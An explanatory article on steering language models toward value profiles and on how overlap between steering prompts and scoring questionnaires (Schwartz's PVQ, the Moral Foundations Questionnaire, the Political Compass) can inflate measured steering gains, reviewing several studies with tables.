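# When a value-steering prompt repeats the questionnaire that scores it

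## What is value steering, and how does a questionnaire score it?

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives, and the opening of that text strongly affects what follows. Researchers use this to give a model a point of view. They put a short description of a person or a set of priorities before the task, and the model answers in line with it. This is called value steering when the description concerns values, meaning what someone considers important in life, such as security, tradition or personal success. The description is the steering prompt, and its target is a value profile, which states which values matter more and which matter less.

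To test whether the steering worked, researchers often use a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. The model answers it with and without the steering prompt, and the difference between the two scores is the measure of success. This test is easy to run, but the prompt and the questionnaire may describe the same value in much the same words. A high score may then show only that the model matched one sentence to another.

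### Why steer a model toward values?

One reason to steer a model's values is to serve the person asking. Many people ask chatbots questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether to leave a job or how to handle a family quarrel, and a model with one fixed outlook will give a cautious person and an adventurous one the same advice. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected questionnaire answers from 959 people in the United States, turned each person's answers into a profile of 19 values, and had a model write advice for 152 profiles chosen to be as different as possible. For each request, their system picks two values that are relevant to the question and rank high for that user, then adds the names and definitions of those values to the prompt. A model might also speak for a person instead of advising them.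 In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used a month of chat messages from each of 20 participants to see how well a model could predict that person's questionnaire answers and respond in their place.

Other researchers want stand-ins for survey respondents, because studies with people are slow and expensive. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) wrote a steering prompt for each of ten basic values and mixed the steered models into a simulated population. One version weights each steered model by the share of people for whom its value comes first, and uses the unsteered model to represent the roughly 53 percent who have no single dominant value.

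Their prompts are two sentences long. The one for self-direction opens "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values self-direction", then explains the value as "independent thought and action", which includes choosing, creating and exploring, and puts the emphasis on "creativity, freedom, and curiosity". Other prompts in the literature are plainer. One template in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) consists of the words "You value", the name of the value, and its definition.

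### Three questionnaires

Here, an instrument is a published questionnaire with fixed items and a scoring rule. Three instruments recur in work on models, and one of them appears in several lengths.

| Instrument | Items | Answers | Result | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait Values Questionnaire, 21 items (PVQ-21) | Two-sentence portraits | Six points, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" | Scores for 10 values | "Being very successful is important to him." |
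| PVQ-40 | Portraits of one or two sentences | Same | Scores for 10 values | "It is important to her to be rich." |
| PVQ-57, also called PVQ-RR | One-sentence portraits | Same | Scores for 19 narrower values, or for the 10 | "It is important to her to care for nature." |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) | 15 on relevance, 15 on agreement | Six points | Scores for 5 foundations | "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal." |
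| Political Compass test | 62 propositions | Four points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | A position on 2 axes | "The freer the market, the freer the people." |

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire so that people with little or no schooling could answer it. Respondents read a short portrait of someone and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" rather than rating abstract words such as "equality". The researcher infers their values from the answers. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* describes three ways of writing the portraits: working from the definitions of the values, paraphrasing items from an older survey, and making that survey's abstract terms more concrete.

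Studies of models usually code the six answers from 1 to 6, with 6 for "very much like me", and score each value as the mean of its items. The documentation of the 21-item scale at GESIS, a German social science institute, reverses the codes, so mixing the two conventions would turn a gain into a loss. Because some respondents rate nearly everything highly and others keep to the middle, Schwartz recommends a correction, such as subtracting the respondent's own average over all items. The corrected score measures how important each value is relative to the others.

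Shorter versions of the questionnaire save time, but they have fewer items per value, so a single odd item can change a value's score a lot. PVQ-21 has two items for each value, except universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which has three. PVQ-57 has three for each of its 19 values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares how consistently people answer the items for one value. On the usual scale, where 1 would be perfect agreement, the average over the ten values is 0.57 for PVQ-21, 0.64 for PVQ-40 and 0.77 for PVQ-57.

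The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes from a different theory, which traces moral judgment to a handful of basic intuitions. The 30-item version covers five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In the second half, they rate statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each foundation has three items in each half, and its score is the mean of the six. Two further items check whether the respondent is paying attention and are not scored. Researchers sometimes change this format when testing models. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) put the moral items on the same six-point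 "like me" scale as the value portraits, so their scores can't be compared directly with those from the original version.

The Political Compass test is a public website, not an academic scale. Respondents must agree or disagree with every proposition, with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into a point on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to 10. Its operators have not published the weights they use, so researchers generally enter a model's answers on the site and read off the position.

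All of these instruments collect self-reports, in which a model describes itself or the person it is playing. A researcher who wants to know what the model does in another task has to study that task separately.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The ten values in Schwartz's theory form a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals, so people who care about one tend to care about the next, while values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who chases novelty (stimulation) will find it hard to preserve old customs (tradition), and someone intent on personal success (achievement) will often get in the way of helping others (benevolence). The circle has two broad oppositions, openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence, which is Schwartz's term for concern with the welfare of others. The pattern also appears in measures outside the questionnaire.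 Schwartz reports a South African sample of 3,210 people in which a separate scale of appetite for change correlated at 0.37 with stimulation and at 0.26 and 0.17 with its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction. Its correlations with conformity, tradition and security, across the circle, ranged from −0.20 to −0.31. If a model behaves as people do, a prompt about self-direction should therefore also raise its stimulation score somewhat and lower its conformity score, though the prompt mentions neither.

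### One scoring run

To test the self-direction prompt with PVQ-21, the researcher first gives the model each portrait with the six possible answers and an instruction to choose one. Because the model's output can vary between attempts, the researcher repeats this and averages the answers; Yehudai and colleagues repeated each prompt 100 times. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure with the steering prompt added at the start.

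In this invented example, the unsteered model averages 4 on the portrait of someone who finds being creative important and 5 on the portrait of someone who wants to make his own decisions, so its self-direction score is 4.5. With the steering prompt added, both averages rise to 6, which makes the score 6. The steering gain, the change in the target value's score between the unsteered and steered model, is 1.5 points. Suppose the prompt also raised the model's average rating across all 21 items from 4.0 to 4.3. After subtracting those averages, self-direction is 0.5 before steering and 1.7 after, so the corrected gain is 1.2 points. The other 0.3 points came from the general rise in ratings.

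The unsteered run matters because models already have leanings. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned one of their steering methods, they counted only the improvement over the unsteered model, so that a setting got no credit for a preference the model already had. (They scored written advice, not questionnaire answers, but the same reasoning applies.) A strong leaning can also hide an effect. Lee and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the responses from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, agreed strongly with the item about the defenseless animal, whatever persona the model was playing. A prompt describing someone devoted to preventing harm can hardly raise that answer, so a small gain there would not show that the steering had failed.

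### When the prompt and the item say the same thing

The steering prompt describes a person with a focus on "creativity, freedom, and curiosity", and one questionnaire item reads "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." A model would answer 6 if it only connected "creativity" with "creative", but it would also answer 6 if it had worked out how such a person would approach a career or an argument with a boss. The steering gain is the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from it which one happened.

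The other self-direction item on PVQ-21 also overlaps with the prompt. It describes a man who likes to be free to choose his activities, and the prompt contains both "freedom" and "choosing". Published prompts do repeat items like this, so this is a practical concern. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* that, even without a steering prompt, an item like the one on being rich may draw a surface-level answer from a model and fail to uncover its underlying values. Putting the answer in the prompt can only make a surface-level answer easier to give.

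A prompt and a questionnaire item can resemble each other in different ways. One is lexical overlap, the share of content words they have in common, excluding words like "the" and "is". "Creativity" and "creative" count as a match only if the researcher first reduces words to their stems.

Semantic overlap is how close two texts are in meaning, regardless of their wording. The power prompt that Yehudai and colleagues use mentions "control or dominance over people", and a PVQ-21 item describes a man who wants "to be in charge and tell others what to do". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing but share no content words. Conversely, the phrase "being creative means nothing to you" shares a word with the creativity item but means the opposite. Researchers usually estimate semantic overlap with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar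 lists.

Form overlap is similarity in sentence pattern, regardless of content. The European Social Survey used the 21-item scale for its first eleven rounds and replaced it with a 20-item one from 2025–26. Every new item begins "It is important to this person", as Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. A prompt beginning "It is important to you to protect nature" would therefore match the new item about being wealthy in form but not in content. One template in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* has much more form overlap, because it is itself a questionnaire item about whether the model prioritises a given value, with five options and "Strongly agree" already filled in. A model could pick up from that how to answer the next item, whatever the value is.

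The obvious remedy is to score with held-out items, meaning items whose wording the prompt's author did not draw on when writing the steering prompt. For example, the new European scale has a self-direction item about developing one's own opinions. The only content word it shares with the self-direction prompt above is "person", which is unrelated to the value. The item would count as held out if the prompt's author had worked only from Schwartz's older definitions. It is still close in meaning to "independent thought", so using held-out items prevents copied wording but not necessarily semantic overlap.

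A stricter requirement is to use a held-out instrument, a different questionnaire or test that is used only for scoring and does not derive from the text behind the prompt. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire would qualify here, but the new European scale would not, because Schwartz supplied its first version and it measures the values of the same theory.

However, a "held-out" item is only kept out of the prompt, and it may well have appeared in the model's training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used inventories, and reports that the models could recall items accurately, understood the scoring schemes, and could adjust their answers to reach a desired score.

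## How closely do steering prompts repeat the Portrait Values Questionnaire?

Published steering prompts vary widely in how much of the questionnaire's text they repeat. Some contain only the name of a value. Others add Schwartz's definition of it or a phrase from another value scale, and some include a completed questionnaire. Comparing each kind of prompt with the items used to score it shows how much a model could gain by matching words alone. PVQ-57 is the easiest version to check, because Yun and colleagues print all of its items. Each item opens with "It is important to her" or a close variant, so the items differ meaningfully only in the words that follow.

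### The value's name alone

A prompt that gives only a value's name repeats very little of the questionnaire, because Schwartz's names are technical terms and the items use everyday language. Six of the ten names (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, conformity, benevolence and universalism) do not appear in any PVQ-57 item, even when words are reduced to their stems. For the other four, "power" appears in two of the power items, "traditional" in two of the tradition items, "achieves" among the achievement items and "secure" among the security items.

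A value's name gives a model little text to match, so the model must have learned what the name means to answer accordingly. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this with PVQ-21. They appended a value's name to a question and compared its effect on the answer with that of the other values' names. If "universalism" steers a model, it should move the answers to universalism items more than "hedonism" or "security" does. They ranked the relevant name from 0, when every unrelated name had a larger effect, to 11, when the relevant name had the largest, so a steerable model's ranks would cluster at 11. But unrelated names often had a larger effect than the relevant one, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the names did not steer the models.

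This result comes from models available in 2024, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and newer models may handle single words better. The test is also demanding, because a value's name could raise the score for that value and still rank low if another word changed the answers more.

A few extra words in the prompt seem to make a large difference to the scores. Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, personas made of a value and three trait words, such as self-direction with freedom, creativity and independence. They took the words from Schwartz's own lists and, when those ran short, from WordNet, a database of related English words. They also built a reverse persona for each value from words that negate it. The model completed the PVQ-57 questionnaire 300 times with each persona.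 Compared with the prompt "You are a neutral individual", every target value scored higher when the words affirmed it and lower when they negated it.

Hyland and colleagues report these differences as t-statistics, which grow with the number of runs. They show that the shifts were reliable, but not how many points the scores moved. The result is compatible with that of Moore and colleagues, who compared names with each other and not with a neutral prompt. The three trait words also add some overlap with the questionnaire that the name lacked. "Independence" and "freedom" are closely related to words in three of the six self-direction items, which describe someone who wants to form her views independently, to plan her activities independently, and to be free to choose what she does. No PVQ-57 item has a word closely related to "creativity".

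### Schwartz's definitions

Prompts that contain a value's definition are closer to the questionnaire's items. This is partly by design, because an item that had nothing in common with the definition would measure the value poorly. For steering, the important distinction is whether a prompt shares the items' wording or only their meaning.

Power is a useful test case because its definition is abstract. Schwartz defines it as social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources. Yehudai and colleagues use definitions like this one in their prompts. PVQ-57 splits power into dominance and resources, with three items for each.

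| Power item on PVQ-57 | Content words shared with the definition | Matching part of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| "people do what she says they should" | people | control over people |
| "have the power to make people do what she wants" | people | control over people |
| "be the one who tells others what to do" | none | control over people |
| "have the power that money can bring" | none | control over resources |
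| "be wealthy" | none | control over resources |
| "own expensive things that show her wealth" | none | resources, status |

The only content word from the definition that recurs in the items is "people". None of the six items contains "status", "prestige", "control", "dominance" or "resources". If the prompt also names the value, as most do, the word "power" adds a match in two items, bringing the number with any shared word to three out of six. The PVQ-40 item about being rich has no word in common with the definition either. Counting shared words would show little overlap, yet every item is an everyday example of something in the definition. To answer them, the model has to connect "resources" with being wealthy, which is a small step for a language model but more than copying.

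The definition of power also overlaps in meaning with items that count toward other values. "Prestige" is close to an achievement item about having people recognise what one achieves, and to an item about protecting one's public image, which PVQ-57 scores under a separate value called face. A prompt about power could therefore raise the achievement and face scores too, and a researcher who looked only at the power score would miss this.

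Self-direction has more overlap in wording. The prompt from Yehudai and colleagues shares words with both self-direction items on PVQ-21, but with only three of the six on PVQ-57. The trait words above share words with the same three. How much a prompt repeats the questionnaire therefore depends on both the prompt and the version of the questionnaire used for scoring.

### Items from a related scale

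In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's answers in one session fit together as one person's would. They took their steering text from a second questionnaire, the Best-Worst Refined Values scale. They ask the model to rate each portrait and end the prompt with "Answer as a person that is", followed by what they call a value anchor, a phrase from that scale. They write that the anchors concern the same values as PVQ-57 but "do not refer directly to the value items to be answered".

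A comparison with the 57 items does not support that description. The anchor for universalism-nature, the part of universalism concerned with the environment, matches one of the items used to score it except for the verb form.

| Value | Anchor in the prompt | An item that scores the value |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism-nature | "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution" | "protect the natural environment from destruction or pollution" |
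| Power-resources | "having the power that money and possessions can bring" | "have the power that money can bring" |
| Stimulation | "having an exciting life; having all sorts of new experiences" | "have all sorts of new experiences" |
| Benevolence-dependability | "being a completely dependable and trustworthy friend and family member" | "be a dependable and trustworthy friend" |
| Conformity-rules | "obeying all rules and laws" | "obey all the laws" |
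| Universalism-tolerance | "being ... accepting of people and ideas, even when you disagree with them" | "accept people even when she disagrees with them" |
| Self-direction-action | "being free to act independently" | "be free to choose what she does by herself" |
| Security-societal | "living in a safe and stable society" | "her country is secure and stable" |

For 13 of the 19 values, the anchor contains every content word of at least one item that scores the value, ignoring word endings and intensifiers such as "very". Some anchors combine two items, such as the hedonism anchor, which joins one about taking advantage of every opportunity with another about enjoying life's pleasures. The other six anchors, including the last two in the table, are looser paraphrases, but each shares at least one content word with an item for its value.

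Two details in the paper slightly complicate the check. Its published list of anchors swaps the two power labels, putting money and possessions under dominance. The table above follows PVQ-57 instead. An appendix also gives three power-dominance questions that are worded quite differently from the version Yun and colleagues print. The paper's other sample items, such as the one about never annoying anyone, match the 57-item list.

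The resemblance is unsurprising, since Julie Lee, Schwartz and four co-authors published the scale in 2019 as another way to measure the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. The list of anchors adds a twentieth, animal welfare. The two questionnaires differ mainly in that best-worst scaling has people pick the most and least important entries from short lists instead of rating each one. A steering prompt uses only the wording, which the two scales share.

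Each copied item also makes up a third of its value's score, because PVQ-57 has only three items per value. Suppose that an unsteered model gives each of the three nature items a 4, and the anchor raises only the item it repeats, to 6. The value's score rises by 0.67 points, although the model has only recognised a sentence. If the anchor also raises the items about caring for nature and defending it to 6, the score rises by 2 points. Rozen and colleagues average the three items before analysing them, so the value scores do not separate these two cases.

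### Do anchored answers fit together like a person's?

The study's main results concern how values relate to one another, and they are harder to explain by copying. Rozen and colleagues ran six models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four added, respectively, an anchor, a title and surname, demographic details with a job and a hobby, and a short persona that the model had written.

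For each combination, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of values rose and fell together over the 300 runs. They then mapped the 19 values, placing those that go together close to each other. They made the same kind of map from the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and that map roughly forms the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. They lined up the two maps and added the squared distances between matching points, so a total of 0 would be a perfect fit.

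With anchors, the misfit was between 0.10 and 0.23 across all models and both temperatures, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt. The figures at the higher temperature, 0.7, show how the other prompts compare.

| Model | Basic | Anchor | Demographics | Persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
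| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The basic prompt is a weak comparison because it is almost the same in every run. The answers therefore barely vary, and a correlation requires variation. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, some values did not vary at all, and the researchers could not calculate a map. Hyland and colleagues met a related problem when they sent GPT-4o-mini each item in a separate request. Nothing connected the answers, and none of the 19 values reached the usual threshold for consistency between its items. When they put all 57 items into one request, 16 values did.

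Names and demographic details are a fairer comparison, since they change between runs without quoting a value scale. Anchors still do much better than either on Gemini and both Llama models, but their advantage largely disappears on Gemma 2. Gemma 2 9B has a misfit of 0.12 with a title and surname and 0.11 with anchors, and Gemma 2 27B fits slightly better with demographic details than with anchors. These near-ties partly depend on the temperature. At 0, Gemma 2 9B has a misfit of 0.23 with names and 0.10 with anchors. GPT-4 does equally well with anchors and with its own personas, but a persona can describe values in passing, as in the paper's example of a marketing manager who is passionate about her career and loves spending time with friends and family.

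A surname contains no text about values, so at least the Gemma models can produce a human-like map without value wording to copy. This makes copying less plausible as the only source of a good map from the anchors. It also means that a good map doesn't prove successful steering toward a particular value. The map depends on how scores move together, so a model could fit it well while missing the target value in many individual runs.

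The researchers also compared the average ranking of the values with the human ranking. Anchors had no special advantage in this comparison. Their rank correlations with the human ranking were between 0.75 and 0.85, and many combinations of model and prompt without anchors exceeded 0.8.

The good maps do not seem to depend on showing the model all 57 items at once, which lets it compare its answers. In the preprint of the same paper, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested this by presenting the items to the Llama models one after another and taking each answer before the next question. The misfit with anchors stayed at 0.18 for the smaller model and rose only from 0.10 to 0.14 for the larger one at temperature 0.

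### The scores of values that the anchor does not mention

To find out why anchors worked, Rozen and colleagues examined how each anchor affected nearby values. They arranged the 19 scores in the order of Schwartz's circle, shifted them so that the anchored value was always at position zero, and averaged the results over all anchors. Every value contributes once to each position on the averaged curve, so a model's general tendency to score benevolence highly, for example, raises the whole curve equally and can't create a peak.

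The curves were smooth waves for every model except Gemma 2 9B. Values next to the anchor scored nearly as high as the anchored value, and scores fell with distance and were lowest on the opposite side of the circle. If a model only copied the prompt, the anchored value would score high and the other 18 would all score about the same.

This is the researchers' best reply to a charge of copying. The model could use the anchor about protecting the environment to answer the item that repeats it. But the anchor doesn't mention wealth or giving orders, so copying wouldn't explain low ratings for those portraits. To produce the wave, the model has to use some knowledge of which concerns go together in people.

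Shared words can't explain the wave either, because some link neighbouring values on the circle and others link opposite ones. The anchor for personal security contains "secure", and so does an item about the security of the country. But the humility anchor describes someone "avoiding public recognition", and an achievement item, on the far side of the circle, describes someone who wants people to recognise what she achieves. A model that matched words would score higher on achievement in response to the humility anchor, which would flatten the wave.

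Similarity in meaning is a more serious alternative explanation. Values are neighbours on the circle partly because they describe similar things, so an anchor about caring for the weak and vulnerable is close in meaning to an item about taking care of people she is close to. A model that rated each portrait by its likeness to the anchor would also give neighbours high scores and distant values low ones, so the curve can't exclude this explanation. The curve also compares the steered scores only with each other, not with unsteered scores. If an anchor raised every score a little and its neighbours' scores a lot, the curve would have the same shape even though no value had fallen below its unsteered level.

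Hyland and colleagues provide some independent support, using prompts without items borrowed from the scale. Their personas for conformity, security and tradition produced similar answer patterns, as the circle predicts. The reversed personas for stimulation and self-direction fell into the same group, so negating an interest in excitement led to answers like those of someone who values tradition. This group also scored distinctly lower on openness to change, a drop on the opposite side of the circle that the averaged curve can't establish by itself.

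Gemma 2 9B remains a problem for Rozen and colleagues' explanation that anchors produce a human-like map because scores decline with distance from the anchor. It was the only model without the wave, yet its misfit with anchors was 0.10 to 0.11, as good as any other model's in the study. Something other than the regular decline must have produced its map.

### A completed questionnaire in the prompt

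Putting a completed questionnaire in the prompt, which Yehudai and colleagues also tried, creates the greatest possible overlap. Each line then contains an item and its answer. If the researcher scores the model with the same questionnaire, the model can look up every answer, so a perfect score shows only that it can find answers in its prompt.

Switching to another version of the questionnaire does not fully solve this. PVQ-21 has the item "Being very successful is important to him", and PVQ-57 has one that says it is important to her "to be very successful". A model with a completed PVQ-57 in its prompt could answer the PVQ-21 item by copying. The completed answers also show how the respondent uses the scale. If that person rated nearly everything 5 or 6, the model can come close to the raw scores by doing the same, without using any information about the person's values.

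A summary of the answers contains much less text to copy. In one part of their study, Yun and colleagues converted each participant's 57 answers into 19 value scores and gave a model only that numerical profile. This removes the wording of the items, so the prompt overlaps with the questionnaire roughly as much as the value names do. They also tested this persona with open questions instead of the questionnaire. Participants had written some of these questions themselves to decide whether someone would make a good friend, such as "What are your hobbies?" They then rated the model's replies without knowing which version of the model had written them.

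## Do moral foundations and Political Compass studies have the same problem?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has the same weakness as the value portraits, mostly in three of its five foundations. The Political Compass test is less affected because its 62 propositions concern particular policies and customs that a prompt can leave out. How much a political prompt overlaps with the test depends on whether the prompt contains a label, a list of positions or a life story.

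### Moral definitions beside moral items

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) steered a model toward one foundation at a time and scored it with the questionnaire. The table shows their definitions, condensed, beside the questionnaire items. An item counts as sharing a key word if it contains the foundation's name or a distinctive word from its definition, ignoring word endings.

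| Foundation | Definition | Items that share a key word | An item that shares only the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness, gentleness, nurturing, not wanting to cause harm | 1 of 6: "cared for someone weak or vulnerable" | "was cruel" |
| Fairness | Justice, rights, proportionality, equity, autonomy | 4 of 6, such as "denied his or her rights" | "some people were treated differently than others" |
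| Loyalty | Patriotism, sacrifice for one's tribe | 2 of 6, such as "showed a lack of loyalty" | "I am proud of my country's history" |
| Authority | Respect for leadership, authority and traditions | 3 of 6, such as "showed a lack of respect for authority" | A soldier obeys orders he disagrees with |
| Purity | Keeping things sacred, pure and free from contamination | 1 of 6: "violated standards of purity and decency" | "did something disgusting" |

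That makes 11 of the 30 items. Care has little overlap because its definition lists good qualities, while most of its items name bad acts such as cruelty and killing. The word "harm" appears in a purity item, which condemns disgusting acts "even if no one is harmed", so a model that only matched words would raise the purity score instead of the care score.

A further problem is that a prompt about what someone cares about nearly answers the relevance questions in the first half of the questionnaire. If the prompt is "You care about justice", the model has to infer very little to rate the relevance of someone being denied their rights.

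### Choosing a prompt by its score

Abdulhai and colleagues used DaVinci2, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They list 26 one-sentence prompts, most of them aimed at a particular moral foundation. For each foundation, they kept the prompt that raised its score most relative to the other four. In addition to the questionnaire, they used a donation task in which the model played a person whom a charity worker asks to donate to Save the Children, with options from $10 to $250.

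| Foundation | Prompt with the best score | Items for that foundation sharing a word | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." | None | $88 |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | 3 | $108 |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | 2 | $145 |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." | 2 | $98 |
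| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." | 2, through "people" and "important" | $112 |
| No prompt | | | $93 |

Not counting the word "person", half of the 26 prompts share a content word with an item for the foundation they were meant to raise. All five loyalty prompts do, but none of the care prompts do. Two prompts come very close to copying the questionnaire. "You have respect for authority" repeats a phrase found in two authority items, and "You are a team player" repeats one from a loyalty item.

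Neither of these ranked first, which is some evidence against pure word matching. "You believe in purity" also failed to rank first, losing to a sentence the researchers had listed under authority. This evidence is limited, though, because they ranked prompts by how far the target foundation rose above the others. A copied phrase could raise the target's score a great deal and still lose if it raised the other scores too. They plot the scores without printing the values, so the gains are hard to compare with those in other studies.

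Choosing a prompt by its questionnaire score and then reporting that score as the result is circular, whatever the prompt's wording. If a researcher tries several prompts and keeps the best, some of the gain will come from luck. The purity prompt looks like an example, since believing that some people matter more than others has no obvious connection with chastity or disgust. Abdulhai and colleagues raise another possibility, that GPT-3's answers on authority and purity are correlated. A second questionnaire could have distinguished between the two explanations.

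The donation task is useful because no questionnaire item is about giving to charity. The model gave 39 percent less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt, and Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that moral foundation scores correspond to behaviour in another task. But the amounts don't closely match the meaning of the foundations. A person devoted to care should be the most willing to help children, yet the care prompt produced roughly the same donation as no prompt, and its results varied widely, with a reported spread of about $35. The experiment shows that a sentence in the prompt can change both the score and the donation, but not that the change in score predicts the change in donation.

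They also tried political labels, such as "You are politically conservative", which share no content words with the items. To see whether the labels worked, they added up the differences between the model's five scores and the average scores of people with those politics. The liberal label reduced the total difference from a group of liberal internet users from 4.03 to 2.53. The conservative label increased the total difference from conservatives in the same sample from 1.23 to 2.44, partly because the model gave fairness less weight than real conservatives do. The model clearly inferred something from the conservative label, but the inference was wrong. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 had absorbed a caricature of conservatism.

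A more recent study, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), has models answer the same 30 items while playing various personas. Averaged over models, one persona raises the authority and purity scores, another raises loyalty and fairness, and a third lowers most foundations. The researchers picked these three for their large shifts, so they indicate how far a persona can move the scores but are little evidence of what a typical persona does.

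### Labels, policy lists and biographies

The Political Compass test asks about specific topics, such as the death penalty, marijuana, abstract art and astrology. If a prompt described someone who supports the death penalty, thinks the rich pay too much tax and wants to legalise marijuana, the model could answer the three propositions on those subjects from the prompt. It would only have to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree".

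A few answers like this can move the final position a long way. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs the test's unpublished weights by submitting answers and observing the scores. On average, changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the position by 1.11 points, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. Five economic positions in a prompt could therefore shift a model by about 5.5 points on a 20-point axis, which would look like a change of ideology even if its other 57 answers stayed the same.

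A label such as "right-wing authoritarian", by contrast, shares few words with the test's propositions. Only four of the 62 contain a word related to "right", "left", "authoritarian" or "libertarian", and two of those use "right" or "rights" in an unrelated sense. To answer the rest, the model has to infer what a right-wing authoritarian thinks about, say, spanking children or public funding for theatres. But the label does repeat the names of the test's two axes. A model trained on text about the test may be able to pick the answers that lead to the named corner without reasoning about politics.

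*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) gave four small open models the Political Compass test once for each of 200,000 biographies, then again with "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" added to each one. The biographies came from PersonaHub, a collection of short machine-written descriptions of people. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with three larger models as well. It put the label at the start of the biography, so that a young mother became "a right leaning authoritarian young mother".

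The table shows the average shift from adding the label to the biography in the 2025 study. Positive numbers are moves to the right or toward authoritarianism.

| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.42 | 2.66 | 0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.52 | 3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
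| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.67 | 7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.20 | 6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.55 | 6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and it moved the large models by about 7 points on the social axis. A shift that large requires changing many answers, and the label's wording can't supply those answers directly. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects, probably in part because the models started in that corner and had less room to move.

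Three of the four small models moved right economically when told they were left-leaning. This looks even less like stable inference when the two studies are compared, because the left-libertarian label's economic effect reversed direction between 2024 and 2025 for all four models. Mistral moved 2.18 points left in the first study and 0.68 points right in the second. Between the studies, the researchers reworded the label, cleaned up the biographies and restricted the output to the four permitted answers. Any of these changes could be responsible, but a model that reliably associated "left" with left-wing economic answers should have moved left despite them.

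Biographies without a label moved the answers much less. In the 2025 study, their average distance from the centre of all positions for the same model was between 0.76 and 1.57 points, though a few landed much further away. When the researchers divided the compass into a grid, the biographies reached 14 percent of the cells for Qwen 2.5 7B and 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Because one biography is enough to fill a cell, a few unusual ones among 200,000 attempts can raise these percentages.

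Many of the biographies used as prompts have political content. One describes a community organisation that wants to challenge water privatisation, which is close to a Political Compass proposition regretting that drinking water has become a branded product. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) prints examples for different corners of the compass, and they differ greatly in how political they are. The authoritarian-right example is a politician with a "conservative agenda", which is an ideological label. The libertarian-right example is a department head who doubts that e-learning works, which contains almost no political information.

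The clearest evidence of inference comes from answers to individual propositions. Bernardelle and colleagues grouped the biographies by theme and found that people in business agreed less than average that land shouldn't be a commodity, while people interested in history agreed more. A description of a successful business owner doesn't have to mention land, so the model has to connect the two. The differences were also concentrated in a few propositions, mostly economic ones, so the model wasn't simply pushing every answer to the right. Still, the researchers say they can't separate general associations like this from memorised knowledge of the test.

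### What random demographics leave unchanged

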